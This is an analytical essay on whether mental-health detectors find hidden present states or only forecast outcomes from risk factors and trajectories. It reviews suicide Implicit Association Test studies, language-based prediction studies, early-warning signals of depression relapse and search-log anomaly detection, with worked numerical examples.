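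Task performance also reflects things other than the mental state being tested. In one task that Jia-Richards and colleagues used, participants touched crosses as they appeared on a screen. Patients in hospital after a suicide attempt responded more slowly than healthy people, but slower responses were also associated with lower socioeconomic status, mood disorders, substance use disorders and less social support. Another task measures how much suicide-related words slow people down when they name the colour of the print. *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which this task classified people poorly.

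Physiological measures have the same weakness, since a fast heartbeat can come from anxiety, anger, coffee or climbing stairs. They are more convincing when two groups differ in only one respect, as in the simulated-office experiment. A high heart rate in one person on one evening is much harder to interpret.

Repeated momentary questions rely on the person's report, but each can be about something small. Suppose the woman gets a prompt on her phone five times a day for two weeks asking whether she is enjoying what she is doing, and she answers no to 60 of the 70 prompts. If she then says that she is fine, the researchers have evidence of a loss of pleasure that she reported one moment at a time without recognising the pattern. The questions may also make her notice it, so the researchers have to record the awareness label before the prompts begin.

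Someone who later says "I was already depressed then and didn't see it" describes both a state and their lack of awareness of it, so such reports could supply both missing labels. But people usually say this after learning that they have depression, so hindsight may influence what they report. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 200 of 1,000 users, and none of the 200 was depressed in March. In September the operator asks everyone whether they were already depressed in March. Suppose the answers depend only on hindsight, with 60% of those with a diagnosis and 10% of those without one saying yes.

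| | Diagnosed and says yes | Not diagnosed and says yes | Total who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged users | 36 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 50 (25%) |
| 800 unflagged users | 24 of 40 | 76 of 760 | 100 (12.5%) |

Flagged users now seem twice as likely to have been depressed in March, although none of them was. The detector forecast the diagnosis, the diagnosis changed what people remembered, and their memories then seemed to confirm the detector. Also asking undiagnosed users doesn't remove this bias. Comparing flagged and unflagged users within the diagnosed group helps more, as long as none of them knows their score. In this example, 60% of both groups say yes, so the apparent success disappears. The operator can also interview some users in March to measure how often their later memories are wrong.

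### The death/suicide Implicit Association Test

In a well-known paper, *Measuring the Suicidal Mind*, Nock, Park and colleagues (2010) presented a forecast of suicide attempts as evidence about a hidden present state. They began from the problem that suicidal thoughts may be undetectable to others "or even by oneself", and wanted a measure that did not depend on what patients said.

Their test asks people to sort words with two keys as fast as they can. In some rounds, words about oneself ("I", "mine") share a key with words about life ("alive", "thrive"). In others, they share a key with words about death ("die", "lifeless"). Someone who associates themselves more closely with death should sort faster when "me" and "death" share a key. The score, called D, is roughly

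D = (average time with "me" and "life" together − average time with "me" and "death" together) / standard deviation of the times

Someone who averages 750 milliseconds when "me" is paired with "life" and 900 when "me" is paired with "death", with a standard deviation of 300, scores −0.5. A positive score means the person associates themselves more closely with death than with life.

Nock and colleagues gave the test to 157 adults at a psychiatric emergency department, 43 of whom had attempted suicide in the past week. Those 43 had higher scores on average than the other 114. The researchers then followed the patients for six months. They tested the forecast on the 91 who had ever attempted suicide, 14 of whom made another attempt:

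| | Attempted again | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D above zero | 7 (32%) | 15 | 22 |
| D below zero | 7 (10%) | 62 | 69 |

After Nock and colleagues adjusted for depression, multiple past attempts, the severity of suicidal thoughts and the predictions of clinicians and patients, a positive score was associated with about six times the odds of another attempt. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 26, because there were so few attempts. If two of the seven attempters with positive scores had scored just below zero instead, the attempt rates would have been 25% among people with positive scores and 13% among the rest.

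The patients' predictions also forecast attempts, while the clinicians' did not, so at least some patients apparently had a fair idea of their own risk. The test added information beyond what they said, but that could be because some patients kept quiet, had not noticed something, or had past experience that affected how fast they sorted the words.

Nock and colleagues say that their study provides no evidence that the association causes suicide attempts or even precedes them, and that it could be a consequence of earlier suicidal behaviour. Everyone in the follow-up analysis had attempted suicide before. The researchers controlled for whether each person had made several attempts, but they could not rule out the possibility that earlier behaviour explained the association.

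The word "implicit" adds to the confusion. *The Brief Death Implicit Association Test*, by Millner, Coppersmith and colleagues, defines it as outside conscious control. People usually notice when they blush, even though they can't control it, so an association can be implicit in this sense and still be noticed. Barnes and colleagues call the same associations "unconscious", a stronger claim that would need a label for whether the person is aware of them.

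Later studies disagree about both of the original results. *Forecasting a Fatal Decision*, a direct replication with patients at a psychiatric unit in France, is the closest to the original. The table compares it with Nock and colleagues' study and three others.

| Study | Patients | Scores at the time of the test | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nock and colleagues | 157 adults | Higher after a recent attempt | Forecast over six months |
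| *Forecasting a Fatal Decision* | 165 patients | No difference after a recent attempt | Forecast over six months |
| Barnes and colleagues | 173 veterans in hospital for suicide risk | No difference after a recent attempt | Odds 1.89 times as high per standard deviation, over six months |
| Brent and colleagues | 1,679 adolescents | AUC of 0.58 for current suicidal thoughts | AUC of 0.59 over three months |
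| Jia-Richards and colleagues | 244 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 30 | Higher after a recent attempt than in patients without suicidal thoughts | Forecast over twelve months, but not after allowing for social support and socioeconomic status |

In the French and veteran studies, the most informative here, the test predicted suicide attempts over the next six months but did not distinguish patients who had just made an attempt from other patients. If the score measures a state that leads people to attempt suicide, we might expect that state to be clearest in the recent attempters. But the veterans were all in hospital because of suicide risk, and those without a recent attempt reported suicidal thoughts nearly as severe as those with one, so both groups may have had the association. Some people may also feel differently after an attempt. A recent attempt is therefore a poor substitute for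 a label of the person's present state, and we can't tell from these studies whether the test failed to detect a state or the comparison was unsuitable.

The French study reports that the test classified 85% of patients correctly, but a figure like this depends heavily on how common attempts are. Among the 91 patients in Nock and colleagues' follow-up, predicting that nobody would attempt suicide again would have been right 85% of the time. A cut-off score of zero was right 76% of the time, but it identified half of those who made another attempt.

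Jia-Richards and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the test because only 19 patients attempted suicide during the study, and the researchers lost contact with 59% of participants, who tended to have more severe symptoms than the rest. However, they cite a study of hospital patients whose scores did not change between admission and a follow-up six months later. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day, so a score that stays much the same for months looks more like a lasting trait than a passing state.

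The largest of these studies, by Brent and colleagues, is also the least favourable to the test. Adolescents' answers to a few questions, on topics such as past suicidal thoughts, negative life events and how connected they felt at school, forecast attempts with an AUC of 0.87, and adding the test left that figure unchanged. The test did somewhat better among those who reported no current suicidal thoughts, the group in which a hidden state would matter most. Its AUC there was 0.67, but the adolescents' answers reached 0.91 in the same group. Evidently, many of those who denied current suicidal thoughts and later attempted suicide had still given enough information for a good forecast. A forecast can therefore work in people who deny such thoughts without detecting anything hidden.

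It is also unclear what a high score represents, because a score can rise when someone associates themselves more with death or less with life. O'Shea, Glenn and colleagues separated the two in large samples of online volunteers in *Decomposing implicit associations about life and death improves our understanding*. A history of suicide attempts was more closely associated with a weaker link between "me" and "life" than with a stronger link between "me" and "death". Among people who had attempted suicide, though, the link with death better indicated how recent the attempt was. The combined score could therefore forecast attempts in two patients for different reasons. A positive score also isn't specific to people at risk. In the small brain-stimulation studies described in *Intermittent theta-burst stimulation with adjunctive D-cycloserine rapidly resolves suicidal ideation*, 9 of 62 patients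 with depression scored zero or above, as did 3 of 18 healthy people.

Some critics doubt that tests of this kind measure anything separate from what people can report. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* argues that what implicit association tests measure in general is very highly correlated with what people report, once measurement error is taken into account. It estimates that even a perfectly reliable test would explain only about 2% of the differences between people beyond what their own reports explain. Schimmack, a critic of the method, also pooled the few studies of whether the suicide version adds to self-report, and found signs of questionable research practices. The paper on the dual-system model, however, cites a systematic review that judged the suicide version's forecasts adequate, though based on few studies.

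Even if the forecasts hold up, they support only the claim that the score carries some information about who will attempt suicide. To find out whether a person is unaware of the association, researchers have to ask them about it. O'Shea and colleagues did ask participants how strongly they associated themselves with death or with life, on a scale from −4 to 4. A patient who sincerely chooses life but repeatedly sorts faster when "me" and "death" share a key might have an association they have not noticed. Nock and colleagues recorded how severe their patients' suicidal thoughts were and how likely the patients thought another attempt was, but neither measure covers the association itself.

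## Checking whether the detector reads risk factors

Labels for a person's mental state and their awareness of it are expensive to collect, and many operators will only ever have a record of later outcomes. They can still use that record to test whether the detector is responding to risk factors that people mention in passing, such as job loss, poor sleep or past illness, rather than to the mental state itself.

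### What counts as a risk factor

Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, point out that researchers use the term both for things that predict a disease and for things that cause it. For example, HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease, but it took more than 35 years of research and the failure of a whole class of drugs to establish that it is not a cause.

Kraemer, Kazdin and colleagues (1997), in *Coming to terms with the terms of risk*, proposed a stricter vocabulary, in which each term depends on what someone has actually shown:

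| Term | What someone has to show | Mental-health example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate | It is associated with the outcome | Biological measures associated with suicidal behaviour |
| Risk factor | It is associated with the outcome and comes before it | Insomnia, for suicidal thoughts |
| Fixed marker | It is a risk factor that cannot change | Being female, for panic disorder |
| Variable marker | It is a risk factor that can change, but changing it leaves the risk as it was | Possibly body mass index, for schizophrenia |
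| Causal risk factor | It is a risk factor, and changing it changes the risk | Insomnia, if treating it makes depression less likely |

In *Biological risk factors for suicidal behaviors*, Chang, Franklin and colleagues (2016) report strong evidence that the biological measures are associated with suicidal behaviors but not that they precede them, so the measures are only correlates. The order is clearer for sleep. In *Sleep disturbances as risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviours*, Harris, Huang and colleagues (2020) pooled 42 studies that followed people over time. They found a weak association overall, though insomnia was associated with roughly double the odds of later suicidal thoughts. Body mass index is a tentative example, because the study described in *Embracing polygenicity* used genetic differences between people to estimate its effect on schizophrenia and found no evidence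 of one, which does not show that there is none.

A factor can be any characteristic of a person, as the youth organisation NC 4-H (2016) notes in a summary of the 1997 paper. That includes sex, body weight and a parent's death decades ago. Some risk factors are mental states, such as mild low mood, but the definitions do not require this.

A detector's score can itself be a risk factor. The woman's high score in March came before her diagnosis in August, and high scores are associated with later diagnoses, so the score is a risk factor for *diagnosis*. It is probably a variable marker, since rewording her messages to lower the score would not make her less likely to need a psychiatrist. It is less clear whether the score is a risk factor for *depression*. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, explains that something associated with a disorder may be a symptom or a result of it, so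 researchers ideally start with people who do not have the disorder yet. If the woman was already depressed in March, her score may have reflected a symptom.

Facts about the past can forecast well on their own. In *Who is really at risk?*, Jacobi, Fittig and colleagues spent three years following 236 college-age women who had high concerns about their weight and shape. The two strongest risk factors were critical comments about eating from a teacher, coach or sibling, and a history of depression. Of the 46 women with either or both, 16 developed a full or partial eating disorder, compared with 6 of the 144 women with neither. A rule based on these two facts therefore identified 16 of the 22 cases and correctly ruled out 82% of the other women, which is as good as many detectors. If the women had mentioned those facts to a chatbot, a detector could have matched that forecast without responding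 to anything about their present state.

### Children's accounts of stressful events

A study published in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a risk factor from a mental state when both affect how people talk. *Natural Language Processing of Youth Speech Predicts Psychopathology Across Adolescence* (Antonacci et al., 2026) used recorded interviews with 204 children aged 9 to 13. An interviewer asked each child about a long list of possible stressful events, from accidents and house moves to bullying and abuse. None of the children had a diagnosed mental disorder then, according to NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026). Researchers assessed them again four or six years later, using a questionnaire on internalizing problems (roughly, anxiety, low mood and withdrawal) and diagnoses of mood or anxiety disorders. About 20% of the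 children had such a disorder by then.

The analysis went as follows:

1. Software transcribed the interviews and worked out who was speaking, so that the researchers could remove the interviewer's words.
2. The researchers described each child's language in four ways: how often the child used certain categories of words, which individual words the child used, which topics came up, and sentence embeddings, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers.
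3. For each description, they trained a statistical model to predict the later internalizing score and tested it on children it had not been trained on.
4. For comparison, they trained a baseline model on demographic facts and a single number for the severity of all the stress in the child's life, as rated by a panel of experts.

| Predictors | Variance explained in held-out children | 95% confidence interval |
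|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0% | −4.1% to 16.1% |
| Word categories | 16.2% | 4.7% to 25.8% |
| Individual words | 7.6% | −2.6% to 15.7% |
| Topics | 13.3% | 5.3% to 20.4% |
| Sentence embeddings | 15.6% | 5.3% to 24.2% |

(A negative figure means that the model did worse than giving every child the average score.)

The model with word categories explained more than twice as much as the baseline. That model also used the child's sex and the experts' stress rating, so this compares language plus the human ratings with the human ratings alone. The intervals also overlap a great deal. The improvement was smaller for diagnoses. Adding language raised the AUC from 0.704 to between 0.709 and 0.735, even though the researchers tested the models on the same children they had used to fit them. They call the gains modest. Stanford's *Kids' speech can signal risk of future mental health problems* calls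 the models "very accurate", which is too strong.

Antonacci and colleagues concluded that style was more predictive than emotional content. The children at higher risk used more function words, such as prepositions, more words expressing absolute certainty and more first-person singular pronouns. Content also mattered. When the researchers scored individual sentences with the embedding model, those with the highest predicted risk often described physical violence or social exclusion, such as a whole school turning against the child. The sentences with the lowest predicted risk tended to be about sports, clubs, school routine and healthcare.

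A child with no diagnosis can still have a good deal of anxiety or low mood, so some of the children may already have had symptoms when they were interviewed. In their supplement and replies to reviewers, Antonacci and colleagues describe demographic facts, stress severity and language as predictors, but no measure of the children's symptoms at the first interview. Neither reviewer asked about one. A child who is already rather anxious at ten may well still be anxious at fourteen, so a model could forecast the later score just by detecting the earlier anxiety.

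The violence and exclusion are the clearest sign that the models used recorded adversity. The models' improvement on the experts' stress rating is not evidence against this, because the rating reduces a whole childhood to one number and the transcript contains far more detail.

The healthcare finding may also partly reflect how much adversity a child reported. Stanford's account describes mentions of therapists and counsellors as a strong protective signal. But several of the low-risk sentences look like interviewer questions that the software failed to remove, such as "Therapist, psychologist, psychiatrist?" and "Antidepressants, stimulants, lithium?". The interviewer asked every child about medication and counselling early in the interview. Some high-risk sentences also look like the interviewer's, such as "Okay, and what happened?", which makes sense only after a child has reported an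 event. If a child had little to report, the routine early questions would make up more of any leftover interviewer speech, and the child would appear to be talking about healthcare, which would then look protective. The supplement does not show how much this affected the results, but removing the leftover questions and running the models again would.

The style findings are the most likely to reflect a present state. Antonacci and colleagues suggest that heavy use of function words may reflect rumination. Some of the children may have been ruminating at the time, but rumination can also be a lasting habit. Other research on first-person pronouns is consistent with both a present state and a risk factor. In *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents*, adolescents who used these pronouns more in interviews reported more depressive symptoms and brooding, but had also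 been through more stress. Most of these associations disappeared in stricter tests, including ones that controlled for stress and self-reported depression.

Style also depends on the events a child describes. A child describing a fight needs pronouns, prepositions and connecting words to say who did what to whom and what happened next, while a child with nothing to report can answer "Soccer" or "Ballet". A measure of style may therefore partly reflect how many bad things the child had to describe. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare children with both similar experiences and similar symptoms at the first interview.

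### Veterans' clinical notes

Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, controlled for known risk much more directly. They studied 27,241 US veterans, 4,584 of whom had died by suicide. They matched each veteran who had died with about five living veterans who were treated at the same facility over the same period and had a similar score on REACH-VET, the Department of Veterans Affairs' system for predicting suicide risk from medical records. Three language models turned the patients' clinical notes into embeddings, and a classifier used these to predict who had died by suicide. Levy and colleagues did this separately for patients at low, moderate and high risk according to REACH-VET, using notes from the last 30, 90 or 270 days.

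The best AUC from language-model embeddings alone was 0.644. With 61 further variables from the patients' records, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and use of healthcare, the best was 0.748. It is tempting to conclude that the records added about 0.10, but the two figures come from different patients:

| Patients, with notes from the last 30 days | Text only | Text and patient records |
|---|---|---|
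| Low risk | 0.644 | 0.669 |
| High risk | 0.586 | 0.748 |

Both rows use the same language model. The records added little for the low-risk patients and a lot for the high-risk ones.

Because patients were matched on the REACH-VET score, the text model was not just recovering that score from the notes. But two patients can have the same score for different reasons, so matching on the total does not balance each risk factor separately. Women made up 3.6% of those who died and 6.9% of the controls, Black patients 5.2% and 10.6%, and patients with a substance use problem 38.8% and 32.5%. Clinical notes often contain such facts, so the text model could still have used them.

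Levy and colleagues also removed all notes from the last six days, so the model could not rely on descriptions of the fatal attempt or the crisis just before it. Patients may still have had suicidal thoughts when the remaining notes were written. Words such as "suicide", "harm" and "thought" were among the most important to the models, so in some cases a clinician had probably recorded suicidal thoughts that the patient had already disclosed. Clinicians also wrote the notes, so at best the notes can reveal a state that a clinician noticed or described, whether or not the patient had noticed it.

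The gain from adding patient records shows that the records contained useful information that the model had not extracted from the notes. To find out whether the notes also contained information missing from the records, Levy and colleagues would have needed a model that used only the 61 variables, but every combination they tested included text. The text probably added very little for high-risk patients with notes from the last 270 days. For these patients, the text-only models had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.52, barely better than chance, while the combined models reached 0.65 to 0.68.

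### Comparing people with the same risk factors

To check whether a detector detects more than risk factors, an operator should first list the known risk factors for the outcome. For depression, these might include past episodes, bereavement, job loss, bad sleep, sex and age. The operator then records which of them applied to each user on the day the user wrote. This requires questionnaires and records as well as the conversation, because a detector can pick up hints of these factors that a human reader would miss.

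The operator can then make the comparison missing from the veterans study by forecasting the outcome from the risk factors alone, from the detector's score alone, and from both together. If the risk factors alone forecast as well as any combination, the score is a *proxy* for them, a term from *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?*, a later paper by Kraemer's group.

It also helps to test the score within strata, meaning groups of people who have the same risk factors. Take the earlier example of 1,000 users, in which 60 of the 200 flagged users and 40 of the 800 unflagged ones later received a diagnosis. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 sleep badly. The same totals could come from either of these detectors:

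| | Flagged users later diagnosed | Unflagged users later diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector that reads only bad sleep** | | |
| Sleep badly | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Sleep well | None flagged | 10 of 700 (1%) |
| **Detector that reads something else too** | | |
| Sleep badly | 42 of 120 (35%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Sleep well | 18 of 80 (23%) | 22 of 620 (4%) |

Once the operator knows how someone sleeps, a flag from the first detector adds no information, but a flag from the second is still informative in both sleep groups.

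This works well for one or two risk factors, but five yes-or-no factors make 32 strata, which leaves about three diagnoses in each. With that many factors, the operator will need a statistical model or matched pairs of users, and probably a larger study.

If the score still forecasts within strata, it may be responding to depression, to a risk factor that nobody listed, or to a listed one that the operator measured badly. Kraemer's group illustrates the last possibility with an invented population in which two imperfect tests measure the same trait. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement with the outcome after correction for chance, the tests score 82% and 75% separately. Counting anyone who is positive on either test raises agreement to 89%. In the same way, a detector could improve on a sleep questionnaire just by providing another rough measurement of sleep. The operator should therefore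 measure the most important risk factors as precisely as possible, for example by recording hours slept instead of "good" or "bad" sleep.

### Changing the risk factors in the text

The operator can also edit conversations and see how the score changes. Suppose a user who writes in a flat tone mentions that her mother died when she was nine. The operator writes a version in which she mentions her mother's retirement instead, and cheerful versions of both. The scores might be:

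| | Flat tone | Cheerful tone |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's death | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Mother's retirement | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Here the death changes the score by 0.39 and the tone changes it by only 0.04, so the detector is mostly responding to the bereavement. If the tone had made the larger difference, the detector would be mostly responding to expressed mood. Expressed mood is closer to a present state, but it is still not evidence of a state that the user has not noticed.

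A single conversation proves little, so the operator needs many of them, and several precautions:

- People who do not know the purpose of the test should rate the mood of each version, with the sentence about the risk factor covered up, to check that the edit left the rest of the text equally sad or cheerful.
- Some edits should change irrelevant details, such as a holiday destination, to show how much the score moves after any edit at all.
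- The test should start with risk factors that are not also symptoms. Waking at four is both, so if removing it lowers the score, the detector could be responding to a risk factor or to depression itself.

These edits show what affects the score. To measure how much of the forecast depends on it, the operator can take conversations the detector has not seen, replace every passage about a listed risk factor with neutral text of similar length, and recalculate the AUC using each person's real outcome. If the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.58, but only to 0.76 when the operator replaces the same amount of text at random, most of the forecasting power came from the risk-factor passages. If it stays near 0.76 in both cases, the detector is using something else in the text. That could still be a trace of the risk factor, since the children's interviews suggest that people's experiences can affect their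 grammar as well as their subject matter.

### When a risk factor produces the state

Someone could object that this distinction between detecting risk factors and detecting depression is too sharp. A childhood loss may lead to a diagnosis because it makes people depressed. If so, a detector that responds to the loss is also indirectly detecting depression.

The first half of this may well be true. Kraemer's group would then call depression a *mediator* of the loss, because it comes after the loss, is associated with it, and accounts for some or all of the loss's connection with the diagnosis. But the depression could begin in June and still be a mediator.

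Even if the loss caused depression by March in some users, a detector that responds only to the loss cannot distinguish them from other bereaved users. If it flags 100 bereaved users and 10 of them are depressed, all 100 get the same score. In one of the paper's examples of mediation, injecting drugs can lead to AIDS through HIV infection. Knowing that someone injects drugs therefore helps to forecast AIDS, but it doesn't show whether that person has HIV now.

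Comparing bereaved users with one another is a fair test of a detector meant to detect depression. Some of these users are depressed and some are not, so a detector that can tell them apart should still forecast diagnoses among them, provided that those who are already depressed are more likely to be diagnosed.

The objection has merit when a listed risk factor is part of the state. Bad sleep may be a cause of depression, a symptom of it or both, and comparing only people who sleep equally badly can hide a detector's real ability to detect depression through its effect on sleep. Schooling and Jones give a similar warning about studies of alcohol and stroke. Alcohol may cause strokes partly by raising blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. An operator should run the analysis both with and without possible symptoms such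 as bad sleep. If the detector's forecasting power disappears only when sleep is included, the operator still needs interviews from March to find out whether the bad sleepers the detector flagged were depressed.

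## Checking whether the detector reads a trajectory

Unlike a childhood loss, which stays the same for decades, a person's mood can change within weeks. A detector may forecast well because it picks up which way someone's mood is changing, even if it cannot tell what that mood is today.

### Level, slope and instability

Suppose three users rate their mood once a week, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best):

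| | Three weeks ago | Two weeks ago | Last week | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

All three have the same *level* today. Their *slopes* differ. Ana is losing a point a week, Ben is gaining one, and Carla has no overall trend. Carla's mood has the most *instability*, with swings of up to six points.

If these trends continue, Ana will be at 2 and Ben at 8 in three weeks, so a good forecaster should rate Ana as at higher risk. A detector that scores Ana higher than Ben isn't using today's level. It isn't using their average mood over the month either, because Ben's average is lower, at 3.5 compared with Ana's 6.5.

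As in the hidden Markov models described earlier, each user has a hidden state, with one rule for how it changes and another for how it shows in text:

mood next week = mood now + drift + chance events

text now = what someone in that mood tends to write + chance variation

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, use a model of this kind for people talking to a chatbot:

p(oₜ, sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × p(oₜ | sₜ)

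Here, s is the user's hidden state, a is what the chatbot last did, and o is what the user writes. The first factor on the right is the rule for change, and the second is the rule for text.

A detector can forecast an outcome from the rule for change alone. Suppose every user's mood is 5 today, half have Ana's drift and half have Ben's, and everyone whose mood falls to 2 gets a diagnosis. A detector that picks up the drift will forecast these diagnoses with an AUC of 1, although all the users have the same mood today.

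The detector can pick up a trajectory only from earlier messages or from a remark such as "it's worse every week". In the opening case, the probe scored a single evening's conversation, so it could have picked up a trajectory only if the woman described one or the assistant had kept her earlier messages.

### Does mood recover more slowly before a relapse?

One theory predicts that a relapse can be on its way while a person's average mood stays the same. It treats mood as a system that returns to its usual level after each disturbance. As the system approaches a tipping point, it returns more slowly, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In the simplest version,

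distance from usual mood tomorrow = φ × distance today + new disturbance

Suppose a bad day leaves someone 4 points below their usual mood. If φ is 0.5, they are 2 points below it the next day and 1 point below it the day after. If φ is 0.8, they are still about 2.6 points below it after two days. Their usual mood is the same in both cases, but with the higher φ, each day's mood resembles the previous day's more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the variance is about twice as large because disturbances accumulate.

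In *Critical slowing down as early warning* (2014), van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues found higher autocorrelation and variance in people whose depressive symptoms were about to change. But they compared different people using one snapshot of each person's emotions, so they could not show that anyone's mood was slowing down.

*Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers, 2016) followed a 57-year-old man with a history of depression, who rated his momentary feelings up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in all. During that period he came off his antidepressant without knowing when the dose would start to fall. His depressive symptoms rose abruptly around day 127. Autocorrelation and variance had risen beforehand, even after the analysis removed slow trends in his average ratings. The result is striking, but it comes from one man. Some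 later papers, including *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, reanalysed his data, so they don't independently confirm it.

The larger tests were less encouraging. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. The table shows four of the studies, with ranges where researchers tried several settings. Sensitivity is the share of people with a marked change in symptoms who had a warning, and false alarms are the share of people without such a change who had one.

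| People studied | Rising autocorrelation: sensitivity | False alarms | Rising variance: sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | 24–30% | 24–30% | 30–38% | 33–40% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36% | 16–25% | 15–38% | 28–33% |
| 41 adults in treatment for depression | 44% | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| 37 adults stopping antidepressants | 37–42% | 6–22% | 26–37% | 6–11% |

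Among the young adults, warnings were about as common in people whose symptoms did not change as in those whose symptoms did, so they did not help distinguish the two groups. In another study, which collected ratings on only three days a week, no warning came before any of the 22 relapses.

The best results come from the people stopping antidepressants. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, describe them as the first systematic evidence that these signals are more common before a recurrence. But the signals preceded recurrence in only 32.9% of patients across the various checks, with an average of 524 ratings per person. The trend in variance differed between patients who relapsed and those who stayed well, but the trend in autocorrelation did not.

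Checking more emotions detects more of the changes but also produces more false alarms. In *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals*, which covers the 41 adults in treatment, 89% of those with a marked change had rising autocorrelation in at least one emotion, as did 62.5% of those without a marked change.

The missed changes have several possible explanations. *Transitions in depression* followed 56 people who were stopping antidepressants and classed only 30.3% of the increases in symptoms as sudden, 42.4% as gradual, and the rest as unclear. A bereavement can also push someone into depression with no earlier loss of stability. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* that many studies did not meet the theory's conditions, for example by measuring the signals too long before the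 change. These are reasonable points, but Helmich and colleagues warn that the theory becomes almost impossible to refute if researchers can always explain a miss in this way.

In all the reviewed studies, the researchers also knew who had changed by the time they looked for signals. Live monitoring would test each person repeatedly, which would produce more false alarms.

Slowing down should precede recovery as well as relapse, so a detector that responds to it could flag people who are about to get better.

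### Rising restlessness and worry

Simpler warnings have done better. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, studied 41 people in remission who were stopping antidepressants. Participants rated how restless they felt five times a day for four months. The researchers took each person's first 28 days as a baseline and then updated a running average:

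new average = 0.1 × today's restlessness + 0.9 × previous average

An alarm went off when this average rose above a limit based on the person's own baseline. For someone with a baseline mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the limit settles at about 36. If their restlessness jumps to 45 and stays there, the average passes the limit on the fifth day.

Restlessness rose in 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well. The two groups started with similar levels of restlessness and depression, so the later change separated them. In 10 of the 15, the detector flagged the rise at least a month before the core symptoms of depression.

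*Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) reports results for other feelings in a sample of the same size and design. Worry and negative thoughts about oneself rose before 18 of 22 recurrences, but also in 8 of the 19 people who stayed well. Stress, irritation and restlessness together rose before only 10 of the recurrences, with 2 false alarms.

According to *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024), rising emotional variability preceded 23–36% of recurrences, with false alarms in 0–16% of people who stayed well. These warnings overlapped little with warnings from rising averages.

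The samples are small, and about half the participants relapsed, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would in most groups. Of the 20 people with a restlessness alarm, 15 relapsed. If only 10% of a group relapsed, and the sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 22% of people with an alarm would relapse.

By the time an alarm goes off, the person is more restless than they were at baseline, so the forecast that day may depend on their present level as well as the slope. The similar starting levels show only that the forecast did not depend on how people were at the beginning.

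### Searches before suicide attempts and drift in conversations

Search histories let researchers compare a person with their own past. Pratap (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, did this for 30 suicide attempts by 26 people. Searches related to suicide methods were unusual for the person before 7 of the attempts, and searches related to anger were unusual before 7. Some changes appeared up to two months before the attempt. But the analysis covered 21 features of people's searching over four time windows, so some unusual values would occur by chance.

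Ren, Kerbrat and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Anomaly Detection Methods to Google Search Logs*, extended the work to 111 attempts by 80 adults. They trained models on searches from more than six months before an attempt, then tested whether searches from the last 14 days stood out from those in the rest of the final 180 days. The best model had a median AUC of 0.75. Models trained on one person's searches did better than models trained on everyone's.

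This design rules out some of the confounders that affect comparisons between people. A childhood loss came before both the last fortnight and the months preceding it, so it cannot by itself explain why the fortnight stands out, though a recent job loss still could.

The result doesn't show that the models detected a trajectory, though. They measured how far someone's searches were from normal, and that distance can be the same whether the person is still getting worse or has been in crisis for two weeks. The result also doesn't indicate that people were unaware of their state, since someone who searches for suicide methods may know that they are thinking about suicide. The researchers had labels for outcomes, but none for people's mental states or awareness of them on the days they searched.

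Chatbot research sometimes uses the language of trajectories for something else. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) try to detect "affective drift", a gradual emotional shift over a conversation that can increase a user's distress. Their method records how likely the chatbot is to use each word on a list of emotion words as it writes a reply. It averages these probabilities over the reply and compares the result with a pattern learned from conversations labelled safe or harmful. The best version distinguished the two kinds of conversation with an AUC of 0.67.

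This is a score for the chatbot's reply and doesn't measure the user's mood. Averaging also discards the order of the figures. To measure a user's drift, researchers would have to score the user's messages at several points and check whether changes in the scores matched changes in independently measured mood.

### Can a trajectory be a present state?

Some mental states exist only over a period of time. Nobody can grieve for just one second, and a diagnosis of depression requires two weeks of symptoms. So perhaps Ana is "spiralling" today, and Ben's mood is "settling". If so, a detector that picks up the trends in their moods is detecting something about them now.

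I think this is right in principle. The model above allows it, since we can define the state as mood and drift together. But we could also define the state to include anything else that helps forecast a diagnosis, and doing so would not turn a forecast into a detection.

Researchers should define "spiralling" using only what has happened so far, so that it means more than being at risk. If they count only people who later become ill, the word is just another name for the outcome. They might instead require a fall of at least three points over the past four weeks, with each week worse than the one before. Ana would then be spiralling today even if she recovers next week.

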